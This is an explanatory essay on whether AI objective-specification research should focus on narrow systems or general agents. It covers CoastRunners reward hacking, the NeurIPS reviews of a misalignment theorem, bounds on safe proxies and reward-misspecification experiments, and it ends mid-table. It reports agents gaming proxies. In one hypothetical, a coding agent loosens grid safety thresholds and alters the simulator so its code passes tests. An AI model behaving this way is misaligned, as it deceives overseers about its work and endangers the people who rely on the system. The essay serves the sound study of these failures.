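# Narrow systems or general agents: which should guide research on specifying AI objectives?

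## What is the dispute about?

Objective specification is the work of stating what an AI system should achieve in a form that developers can train or instruct it to pursue. Developers can rarely specify exactly what they want, so they choose a measurable proxy, such as a game score, a count of clicks or a human judge's rating, and train the system to score highly on it. The true objective is what they actually want, whether or not anyone can write it down. The proxy and the true objective often rise together for a while and then diverge. Researchers disagree about how much this divergence matters for a system built and tested for one job, as opposed to an agent that can act across many.

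### A boat race as the standard example

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes the usual illustration. The team had trained an agent to play a video game called CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, in which a rule called the reward function scores the results of the agent's actions and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most people would say the aim of CoastRunners is to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The team assumed that the score would still reflect how well the agent raced, so they included the game in an internal benchmark.

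The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally.

Here the score is the proxy and winning the race is the true objective. Circling the lagoon is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the intended task. Overoptimisation is a related process in which a proxy is optimised past the point where further gains on it make the true objective worse. A boat that cannot steer hits no targets and finishes no races, so early training presumably improved both the score and the racing, and the score rose at the expense of the race only later. But OpenAI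 described the agent's final behaviour and not how it developed, so CoastRunners is direct evidence of reward hacking and only suggestive evidence of overoptimisation.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives two reasons why proxies, such as a game's score, are often unavoidable. Sometimes the true objective is achieved too rarely to learn from. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, a program can easily detect a win, but agents win so seldom that rewarding only wins teaches them nothing. Developers commonly train agents on the game's score instead, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents learned to stay in the early levels killing monsters. In other cases the true objective, such as a suitably polite tone in conversation, is too hard to state precisely.

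Dharna and colleagues also point out that the CoastRunners agent would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the track had no lagoon, even under the same scoring rule. The flaw therefore lies in the combination of the rule and the track. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) contains a miniature version, in which a boat on a small grid earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. This reward is supposed to draw the boat around the track, but the boat can earn the same points by stepping back and forth on one tile, and the reward does not distinguish between the two behaviors.

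### Two other things that go wrong

Overoptimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a system memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models from human judgements, explains that an overfitted system does worse on new data for the same task, while an overoptimised system does improve on its measure, but the measure was never quite right. The boat could circle its lagoon in a hundred new games and score well in all of them. The routine check for overfitting applies the same measure to new data, so a badly overoptimised system can pass it. A tester needs a different measure, or a person watching the screen, to catch the fault.

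An objective can also be wrong because of a plain mistake. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a language model being trained on human ratings when a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. Training then pushed the model towards whatever the raters liked least. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty term, which kept the text fluent. The raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

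The proxy there was wrong from the first step, and restoring the correct sign fixed it. Both sides of the dispute agree that engineers should find errors like that. In CoastRunners, the code did what its programmers intended, but the score didn't track what they believed it did. Engineers who trust testing sometimes call that a mistake too, but reading the code would not have revealed it.

OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players, having people judge its runs, or letting it infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games. OpenAI added that very little human feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. That seems right, because a person who watches the boat for a minute can see what is wrong, and it is a large part of why some researchers are unworried.

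### The 2020 reviews

The disagreement is unusually easy to see in the peer reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a paper submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The paper models a person who cares about many features of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. It proves that, under certain conditions, optimising any such fixed objective indefinitely leaves the person worse off without limit. Four anonymous reviewers commented, the authors replied, and the reviewers could then change their scores.

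Reviewer 4 of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS 2020) thought the paper was extremely well written and its formal approach clear, but wrote, "I fundamentally disagree with the setup of the problem." The reviewer took the paper to assume an agent with task-general capabilities that can perform arbitrary tasks and actions, and replied that no such system existed and that, for technical or ethical reasons, none might ever exist. The reviewer argued that people design AI agents for specific, limited tasks and would keep doing so for the foreseeable future. On this view, creating an objective and testing it until the system performs safely and efficiently enough is simply part of engineering such an agent. The reviewer also doubted that a fixed list of numbers, reduced to a single value, could capture human preferences over broad tasks, and concluded that the work had low significance,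 both for present problems and for "the big picture".

This is a serious objection. Engineers who build a braking controller try an objective, watch what happens and change it. If all real systems are developed this way, then a theorem about optimising one fixed objective indefinitely describes something that no competent team does.

The paper partly agrees with Reviewer 4. Its second half lets the person replace the machine's objective at regular intervals, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that in practice "objectives are the subject of constant iteration". Reviewer 4 said that this interactive version better reflected how people really design agents. Both sides accept that objectives get revised, but they disagree about what this shows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell see revision as a remedy that works only under conditions, such as a machine that does not change the world faster than people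 can react. The reviewer sees it as ordinary engineering, very different in spirit from what they had in mind, and takes the fact that engineers already do it as a reason to find the paper's main result unimportant.

The authors replied that their results apply wherever an AI system can steer its environment towards undesirable states and the overall objective is complex, meaning that it depends on many features of the world that are hard to measure or describe. They did not defend the idea of a general agent, and neither condition depends on how many tasks the system can do. They gave the example of content recommendation, the ranking of videos, articles or posts for users, and promised to add it to the paper.

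In the published version, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine designers of a content-ranking system who care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Because users have limited attention, whatever attention the ranking devotes to the proxy is taken from diversity and well-being. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls, and it ends up negative whichever two of the four goals the designers choose. The quantities are made up and satisfy the theorem's conditions. The example shows that a system with one task can fit the model, but data would be needed to show whether real platforms behave this way.

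Reviewer 4 wrote in the NeurIPS reviews that the reframing could make the work "feel more grounded in a near-term problem", and raised the score but withdrew none of the earlier criticisms. Reviewer 1 had first rated the paper moderately below the acceptance threshold, mostly because readers might not notice how much it depended on its assumptions, and raised the score to 7 when the authors agreed to present a simpler model. Reviewer 1 also liked the idea of more near-term examples but did not think the conference should insist on them, writing that "long-term safety work should be publishable in Neurips too."

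The NeurIPS meta-reviewer, who summarised the reviews and gave a judgement, listed one concern about applicability to current real-world settings and another described as "more philosophical". The meta-reviewer judged that the technical contributions outweighed both, and asked for more theory papers that start discussion by "formalizing accepted lore". NeurIPS therefore accepted the paper without having to decide whether Reviewer 4 was right about narrow systems.

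### Several claims in one objection

The dispute is difficult partly because Reviewer 4 made several claims at once, and some could be true even if others are false. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found the same problem in the wider argument over "near-term" and "long-term" AI research. They argued that those labels combine how advanced the systems are, how far off the impacts are, how certain the impacts are and how extreme they are, so people respond to claims their opponents did not make. In one of their examples, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned about superhuman AI, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied by using a survey of experts to argue that it was not close, although Bostrom's argument did not depend on it being close.

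Reviewer 4's claim about what systems exist is now out of date. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and that its $20-a-month plan includes always-on agents called dots. A dot watches the user's email and calendar without prompting and browses websites on its own cloud computer. With permission, it can sign in to accounts and pay for things, though the user confirms each payment. Coding agents are a less clear case because programming is one field, but a system that writes and runs its own programs has a very open-ended set of actions. Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex passed 20 million weekly users in August. ITWeb's *AI app boom exposes cracks in the code* cites a survey by the software company JetBrains, which found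 that about 90 percent of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly.

Reviewer 4 contrasted "arbitrary tasks and actions" with systems that people design for specific and limited tasks, and a dot is plainly not one of those systems. A strict defender of the reviewer could say that the quoted phrase still describes nothing on the market, since none of these agents can do literally every task, but that defence seems weak given the contrast the reviewer drew.

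The claim that testing suffices does not depend on any of this. General agents might turn out to be testable, and some narrow systems might not be. Reviewer 3 pointed out in the paper's NeurIPS reviews that people are not aware of all the attributes that matter most to them, and testers can check only for what they think of. In CoastRunners the missing attribute was visible on the screen, but community well-being is hard to observe so directly.

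The reviewer also doubted that human preferences can be reduced to one number, particularly for broad tasks. The authors replied that functions that do this are fairly standard in economics, but granted that they are not a perfectly natural description of every situation. The doubt counts against the paper's picture of the true objective but supports its premise, because if no single number can express what people want, any numerical reward that developers give a system for a broad task leaves something out. There is some formal support for treating broad tasks separately. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a mathematical study of when optimising a proxy is safe, reports a tension between using reward functions to specify narrow tasks and using them to align AI systems with human values.

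What makes research significant is a different question, which more facts about AI systems would not answer by themselves. Reviewer 4 wanted a paper to capture real problems, Reviewer 1 was content with problems that may come later, and the meta-reviewer valued making a familiar worry precise. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty and extremity as reasons people have for choosing a topic. Some prefer problems they can already observe, while others prefer those whose consequences would be worst. Two researchers could agree on every fact about recommender systems and still disagree about which of these kinds of problem to study.

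Now that general agents exist, one reason for the objection no longer holds, but the others are unaffected. The complaint that a theory of general agents is about nothing real is also weaker, though this particular theory may still describe them poorly.

### What "narrow" can mean

Researchers also disagree about whether generality is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a scheme by Morris and colleagues that classes each system as either narrow or general, and a critique of that binary by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they prefer degrees of generality, which they score separately from efficacy, goal complexity and autonomy. Efficacy, in their usage, combines how much a system can change in its environment with how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity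 covers, among other things, how long a plan the goal requires. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. They scored four systems from 0 to 5 on each property.

| System, as scored by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Generality | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
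| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with software tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The scores are the authors' judgements, not measurements, and the systems are old. Still, the columns rank the systems in different orders, which they would not do if narrowness were a single property. The chatbot handles a wider range of tasks than the car, but the car's efficacy score is twice as high because the car acts directly on streets with people in them, while the chatbot affects the world only through what users do with its words.

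How capable a system is and how many tasks it can do are separate questions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a scheme by Morris and colleagues in which AlphaGo, which only plays Go, ranks as a "virtuoso", a level that requires skill at the 99th percentile. In the same scheme, the general chatbots of the time ranked at the level of an unskilled person.

The number of actions available to a system can also mislead. A content recommender does little except rank items, but it may rank them for a large part of a country's population. This report uses "reach" to mean the extent to which a system's actions can change what people care about, whatever its task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions. Both deal with the same subject matter, but the second has greater reach because it can act. They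 also observe that building an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users sharply raises the agent's efficacy. The model need not change for this to happen, so reach depends on deployment as much as on design.

Time horizon also varies independently. AlphaGo optimizes for a win that may be a couple of hundred moves away, but winning changes nothing outside the board. A ranking system rewarded for the next click optimizes for an outcome only seconds away, but the habits it encourages in users may last for years.

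The CoastRunners agent was narrow in nearly all these senses, since it had one game to play, a few controls, and no effect on anything outside the game. That is why OpenAI could call the result "harmless and amusing". Reviewer 4 spoke of limited tasks, but the confidence in testing also depends on the other senses, because an engineer can observe most of what a system will do before anyone relies on it if the system has few actions and a short horizon. The authors' reply was based on reach and the complexity of what people value. A content recommender has a limited task and wide reach, so it is narrow by the reviewer's description and still meets both of the authors' conditions.

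## Does the mathematics of optimising the wrong measure assume a general agent?

The equations in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* describe what people value, which of those things the proxy omits, and how much a machine can change the world. Reviewer 4 took the paper to be about an agent that can perform arbitrary tasks, but the equations don't include tasks, and a system with one job can satisfy them. Several of the paper's assumptions are still demanding, and a system that can change very little fails some of them.

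### The model and its theorems

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world by L numbers, called attributes, each of which measures something a person cares about. The person always prefers more of any attribute. The attributes draw on a shared resource, such as money or attention, so raising one leaves less for the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person can change the world only through a machine, and gives it a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The machine then moves the world from one feasible state to another to make the proxy as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about the algorithm it uses.

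Theorem 1 is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. For the proof, suppose the proxy omits well-being, and well-being is still above its floor. The machine can lower well-being slightly and use the resource this frees on something the proxy counts. That raises the proxy, so the process had not settled.

As the authors point out, this may not be a bad result, since the floor might be quite comfortable. Theorem 2 shows when it is bad. For any level of utility, however low, full optimisation of the proxy takes the person down to that level or below it if the floor of even one omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every proxy that omits an attribute, provided that the feasible states above any given level of utility form a compact set. Roughly, that means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

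Diminishing returns are the natural way to meet this condition. As an attribute grows, each further unit of resource devoted to it adds less utility, so a trade that was worthwhile at first eventually stops being worthwhile. To prove that diminishing returns suffice, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that utility and resource use are both sums with a separate term for each attribute, and that each unit of any attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resource.

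Much depends on the floors. For any particular set of floors, the loss has a limit. The result is alarming only where something the designers left out can become extremely bad and the machine can make it so.

Reviewer 1 restated the theorems in plain prose, which made some of them sound almost obvious. In the reviewer's version of Theorem 2, going arbitrarily far lowers utility arbitrarily unless there is some way to go arbitrarily far without lowering it. The reviewer thought that the results depended heavily on the assumption that more is always better, and that the setting was too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement learning problem. That seems fair. The theorems are useful mainly because they show which assumptions produce the harm, so a reader can check those assumptions against a particular system.

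### A recommender with numbers

In the paper's content recommender, A is advertising revenue, B is engagement quality, C is content diversity and D is community well-being. True utility is A + B + C + D, the proxy is A + B, and the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. In the paper, the platform starts with a chronological or random ranking, under which diversity and well-being are high. The starting point and floors below are illustrative, as is the assumption that A and B rise together while C and D fall together.

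| State | A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimisation | 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Back to the starting utility | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End, with a floor of 0 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| End, with a floor of 3 | 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |

Utility rises from 16 to 20 and then falls to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the utility generated as eventually negative, which here means lower than at the start. With a floor of 3 under diversity and well-being, the same proxy and unlimited optimisation produce a final utility of 18.8, worse than the balanced state but better than the start. Any floor above 1 leaves the designers better off than when they began.

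Utility returns to its starting value only when the proxy reaches 14, just short of its maximum of about 14.1. An optimiser that stopped after 98 percent of the possible gain in the proxy would have left the designers slightly better off than at the start. This depends on the starting point. If the platform had started in the balanced state, any gain in the proxy would have reduced utility.

The example shows a loss from overoptimisation, but not the unlimited loss in the theorem it illustrates. Although the authors write that it meets the conditions of Theorem 2, the model requires that lowering an attribute always frees some of the resource. In the example, pushing diversity below zero would use up attention again, because the square of a negative number is positive. Utility therefore stops falling at 14.1, however low the floor.

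In all of these variations the system has one task. The result depends on how bad the omitted attributes can get, which is part of the system's reach, and on how hard the system optimises. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a transformative AI that allocates the output of a whole economy. People need two kinds of goods, but the AI's objective counts only the first. The second might be fresh water or breathable air. Providing the second kind uses resources and adds nothing to the objective, so the AI provides as little as possible, typically none, and people die out. The argument is almost the same as for the recommender, but the worst outcome is human extinction instead of a dull feed. In one variant the AI cannot yet produce the first kind of good without the second, so extinction is delayed until someone discovers the technology to do so.

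The environment can also be small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a small artificial environment with a final goal that gives a large reward and an intermediate state that is useful only as a step towards it. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy matches the true reward except that it also gives a twentieth of the final reward for each step in the intermediate state. If the goal is worth 100 and the wait lasts 1,000 steps with no reward, pursuing the goal averages about 0.1 per step, while staying in the intermediate state yields 5 per step, so the best policy under the proxy never reaches the goal. This misalignment is severe within the environment but changes nothing outside it.

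### The two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions. The first is to require the machine to keep every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, because nothing else has changed. But a gain may be impossible. In the recommender example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units, and revenue and engagement already use the other 2, so the system cannot improve anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that their guarantees don't cover how much utility the person gets.

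Reviewer 3 objected that holding things constant is often undesirable in itself. If a tree is growing and its height is not in the proxy, the machine has to keep cutting it back. The reviewer concluded that the method suits only a static world where nothing but the machine causes change, and wrote after the authors replied that their reply had not really addressed this.

The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy, with the option of switching the machine off at each check. Alone, this guarantees the person no better than the outcome of zero they would get by switching the machine off immediately, because between checks the machine might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The paper therefore assumes that the machine is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for those in the proxy.

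Under that assumption, the person should choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility from spending a little more of the resource on an attribute. At the start of the recommender example, the sensitivity of revenue and engagement is 0.5, and that of diversity and well-being is about 0.07. The remedy therefore selects A + B, the same proxy that does the damage if it is optimised for too long. The person prevents the damage by no longer using it at the balanced state, where all four sensitivities equal 0.1 and optimising A + B any further would lower utility. The guarantee requires a machine that changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not obstruct attempts to change its objective.

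Combining the remedies works better. In each round, the person puts the most and least sensitive attributes into the proxy, and the machine holds the rest constant. In the example, the first round could trade diversity for revenue, raising utility from 16 to 18, and the second could trade well-being for engagement, raising it to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best feasible state.

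Reviewer 3's objection to updating is harder to answer than the one about the tree. To work out the sensitivities, the person needs to know the true utility function and how the attributes trade off against one another, but someone who knew that function could give it to the machine. The authors might reply that the person needs only to rank what matters most at the moment, which requires less than a full utility function, but nobody can rank an attribute they have not thought of.

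How serious this is depends on the system. For a lift controller, engineers can probably list and measure nearly everything that matters, such as waiting times, energy use, wear and ride comfort. Updating the objective should work well there, much as Reviewer 4 supposed. But if a platform's engineers cannot measure well-being, they have no reliable way to tell when the platform has passed the balanced state.

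### Proxies that omit nothing

Listing every attribute does not fully solve the problem. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) discusses when maximising a proxy is harmful, and suggests that the answer causes problems for applying decision theory. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) summarises Neth's criticism that the 2020 model considers only proxies that omit something, when a proxy can also include every attribute but combine them too simply.

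Cross and colleagues consider the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that each such state maximises some proxy of this kind, even though the proxy increases with every attribute. So if people place a low value on even one of these states, optimising some complete proxy leads to it. In the example, a restaurant agent buys ingredients and prepares meals. It has accurate data on the number of meals and on customer satisfaction, and its objective rewards both. It may still end up serving as many meals as possible with satisfaction at its minimum.

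In another example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. One of the four possible settings makes two trains collide. The agent's values could match people's on the other three settings and still rank the collision highest, so a check that allows one disagreement in four does not rule out a collision. An engineer can try four settings by hand, but twenty switches would have over a million settings.

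Both agents are narrow, so these results do not need a general agent either. But Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. In the recommender example, designers who include all four attributes in the proxy can get the weights quite badly wrong and still do better than if they had left the ranking alone. If revenue and engagement get twice the weight of the others, full optimisation ends at a utility of about 19. The gain disappears only when the ratio reaches seven to one, and at ten to one utility ends at 15.5.

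### How much a safe objective must specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. Training a system to copy what a person does is different, because it scores the actions themselves. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but this is risky because the agent may find a method that nobody would have approved.

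In their model, the agent knows its environment and chooses the policy that scores best on the proxy. They define catastrophe using two reference values. The "contemporary value" is the best an agent can achieve with no information about its environment or the designer's wishes. Their example is a robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The "primordial value" is what the designer gets when a highly capable agent optimises a goal unrelated to the designer's wishes. They expect this to be much worse, because such an agent would rearrange the world in ways that suit nobody. They place a safety threshold between the two values and call any performance below it catastrophic.

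Their main theorem is a lower bound on how many bits of information the proxy must carry about the true objective if performance is to stay above the threshold. Write t for the threshold, b for a baseline term (the primordial value plus half its standard deviation) and a for the expected attainability of the most attainable outcome. Attainability is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The bound is then:

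bits ≥ (1/a) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

The part in square brackets measures how far apart t and b are. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, it comes to about 2.3 bits. The proxy then needs at least 23 bits if expected attainability is 0.1, and about 2.3 million bits if it is one in a million.

Attainability matters because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible. Telling the agent about one safe outcome is of little use if that outcome proves unattainable. In the simplest case in the paper, outcomes fall into 1/a groups and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The proxy therefore has to rank a safe outcome highest in every group, and the designer has to meet the requirement in the brackets once per group. The paper compares this to a contingency plan.

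A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so a designer who taught the agent through human comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them in the one-in-a-million case. That is a lot of work but not impossible, and the result would fit in about 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they have much larger numbers in mind. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, since each outcome is a long record of prompts, data and logs. They also suggest that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

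The terabyte figure seems too pessimistic. In the paper's own derivation, the information needed to pick out a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one in a thousand is safe, identifying one takes about 10 bits, however long its full description would be. It would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare. They may be that rare in some environments, but the paper does not establish this for the coding agent.

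### Are outcomes really independent?

The bound also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, which the authors list as a limitation. Under this assumption, an agent that learns one outcome is good learns nothing about any other. Real preferences are correlated. Someone who dislikes a blackout on Tuesday will dislike one on Wednesday, and a reward model (a reward function learned from human judgements) is useful only because it generalises from the examples people have rated.

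Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem. They divide the outcomes into cells and assume that the reward is the same throughout each cell but independent between cells, so the agent generalises perfectly within a cell and not at all beyond it. The bound keeps the same form, but attainability is now the chance of reaching at least one outcome in the cell. They then argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes are probably about equally attainable. In the extreme case, where either the whole cell is attainable or none of it is, the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome in it, and as much information is required as before.

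The bound depends heavily on that extreme case. For example, a cell might contain 1,000 outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a thousand. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the cell's attainability is also one in a thousand, and with the threshold and baseline used above the proxy needs at least 2,300 bits. If each outcome is attainable independently of the others, the chance that at least one is attainable is 63 percent, and the bound drops to about 4 bits. The truth presumably lies somewhere between and depends on the environment. The paper leaves other kinds of generalisation to future work.

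People also tend to care about broad categories. "The power stayed on" covers a huge number of records of an electricity grid, and a competent operator can nearly always reach one of them. If preferences mostly concern categories like that, attainability is close to 1 and the bound requires very little. The best reply would be that a capable agent can reach strange outcomes inside the category, such as a grid that stays on because someone has disabled its safety shutdowns. People do not value those outcomes in the same way, so the categories would have to be much finer.

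Another assumption in the model matters more for narrow systems, namely that the designer writes the proxy with no information about the environment beyond what the true objective reveals. Engineers who tune a lift controller for one building know which outcomes are possible there and need no contingency plan for the rest. Attainability in the bound is then about 1, which leaves only the 2.3 bits in the brackets. A general agent that has to work in environments nobody has described in advance is much closer to the situation in the theorem.

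### What counts as a catastrophe?

By November, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy had changed their definition of catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls it "problematic" to define catastrophe by what a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, because this assumes something non-obvious about the environment. The new definition uses two reference points. The first is a baseline, the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The second, "orthogonal value", is the value of a course of events that is unrelated to human preferences and has the simplest possible description. In Minecraft, a video game in which players build structures out of blocks, that course of events might leave random blocks, or only air, where a player had spent a long time building a city.

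Performance is catastrophic to a degree between 0 and 1, depending on how much of the drop from baseline to orthogonal value has occurred. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm but causes only a tiny part of this drop. In the paper's worked example, a simple grid world, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

Cross and colleagues use a looser definition. They call a proxy η-catastrophic if optimising it without limit always lowers expected human value to some number η or below, and fully catastrophic if doing so brings about the worst possible state. Marklund and colleagues object that a malicious agent would produce the worst possible state, whereas the usual worry is about an agent that does damage while pursuing something else.

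The November definition seems the most useful of these for comparing narrow and general systems, because it separates ordinary harm from disaster. If a ranking unrelated to the designers' wishes is worth 0, the overoptimised recommender's fall from 16 to 14.1 takes it about 12 percent of the way there. That is a real loss from a narrow system, but few people would call it a catastrophe. The new definition does not invalidate the inequality in the March paper, but anyone who calls the outcome catastrophic now has to show separately that it comes close to orthogonal value.

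### Why a weaker optimiser can do better

The March paper also contains a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. The agent begins with a mixture of harmless, uninformed policies and shifts towards those that score well on the proxy. A single number, the optimisation pressure, sets how far it shifts. They prove that for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a level of pressure at which the agent does better than the contemporary value. This requires only that some of the harmless policies are sometimes better than others.

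In the proof, the proxy is a faint signal of the true reward plus unrelated noise. A small shift towards higher proxy scores leads, on average, to better policies. But under extreme optimisation pressure, the agent looks for the outcome with the highest score, and that score may well be due to the noise. The recommender behaves similarly, gaining 4 points of utility if it stops at the balanced state and losing almost 2 if it continues to the end.

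This is only an existence result, so it does not tell a designer how much optimisation pressure to apply, and the guaranteed improvement might be tiny. Marklund and colleagues mention two common ways to limit pressure in practice, keeping a trained model close to the one it started from and stopping training early. Both also limit how much good the system can do. Still, the theorem supports the idea, which engineers of modest systems have long relied on, that a flawed objective can be good enough if nothing optimises it too hard.

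### Which assumptions does a narrow system break?

A lift controller does not meet most of the assumptions behind the alarming results. It can affect few things that people value, and if separate hardware limits the lift's speed, it cannot push those things to very low levels. Its engineers know the building and can revise the objective after watching the lift run. But Theorem 1 can still apply. If the proxy counts only waiting time, and shorter waits require more energy, the controller will keep increasing its energy use until it can't shorten them any further, and the engineers will see the increase on the electricity bill.

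The boat in CoastRunners could affect even less. It may not have been capable of catastrophe at all by the March definition, which requires an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal to do much worse than one that does nothing useful. Neither agent could do much harm in a boat race.

A content recommender, by contrast, can meet the central assumptions of the 2020 model. Its designers can revise the proxy, but the guarantee that comes with revision holds only if they know how much the omitted attributes currently matter. Only evidence from real platforms can settle how low well-being can go, because the mathematics does not determine it.

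Marklund and colleagues' own example combines a narrow assignment with very wide reach. A utility company uses a superintelligent coding agent to maintain the software that manages an energy grid, and rewards it for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce the number of outages, and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and colleagues grant that designers can usually patch a failure once they have identified it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

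Generality does matter indirectly. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) derives from five axioms that an optimised agent will put too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluators do not check. It also proves that the share they can check falls towards zero as the agent gets more tools, because the aspects of quality multiply with the combinations of tools, while evaluation grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. Even if only pairs of tools interact, 5 tools make 10 pairs and 50 tools make 1,225. A narrow system with few tools can have few enough combinations for testers to cover. The result depends on the combinations raising different issues, and if most raise no new ones, testers can skip them.

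A general agent does not necessarily satisfy the assumptions either. Developers often train a system for a limited time and then deploy it with frozen parameters. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system does not explicitly optimise an outcome-based objective while people use it, and they leave open when it would behave as if it did. Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of safety research, praised the 2020 paper as a nice formalisation of several important points. In the same issue, Shah did not much like the general picture of AI risk as a utility maximiser pursuing the wrong reward function, and guessed that this opinion was in the minority.

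## Does the problem grow with capability when the task stays narrow?

Goldilocks' Law implies that a weak optimiser can do some good by pursuing an objective that would lead a strong one to do harm. Researchers can test this in a narrow system by making it more capable while keeping the task and the proxy fixed. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, did this with nine flawed proxies, and the true reward fell as capability rose in five cases. Later experiments, mostly on language models, often show damage from training too long against a flawed reward, but their results conflict on whether larger models are worse affected.

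### Nine flawed rewards in four tasks

Each agent performed one task in a simulator. In the traffic task, it drove one or more cars among simulated human drivers. In the pandemic task, it raised, lowered or maintained the level of social distancing in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose task, it chose an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flew a plane over a river and shot at enemies.

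Pan and colleagues wrote a true reward for each task and built proxies with three types of flaw. A proxy with the wrong weights includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. A proxy with the wrong concept measures something different, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A proxy with the wrong scope covers only part of the relevant area, such as speeds on the highway but not on local streets. They trained each agent on a proxy and scored it on the true reward.

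| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Type | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commuting time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | Weights | No | No |
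| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
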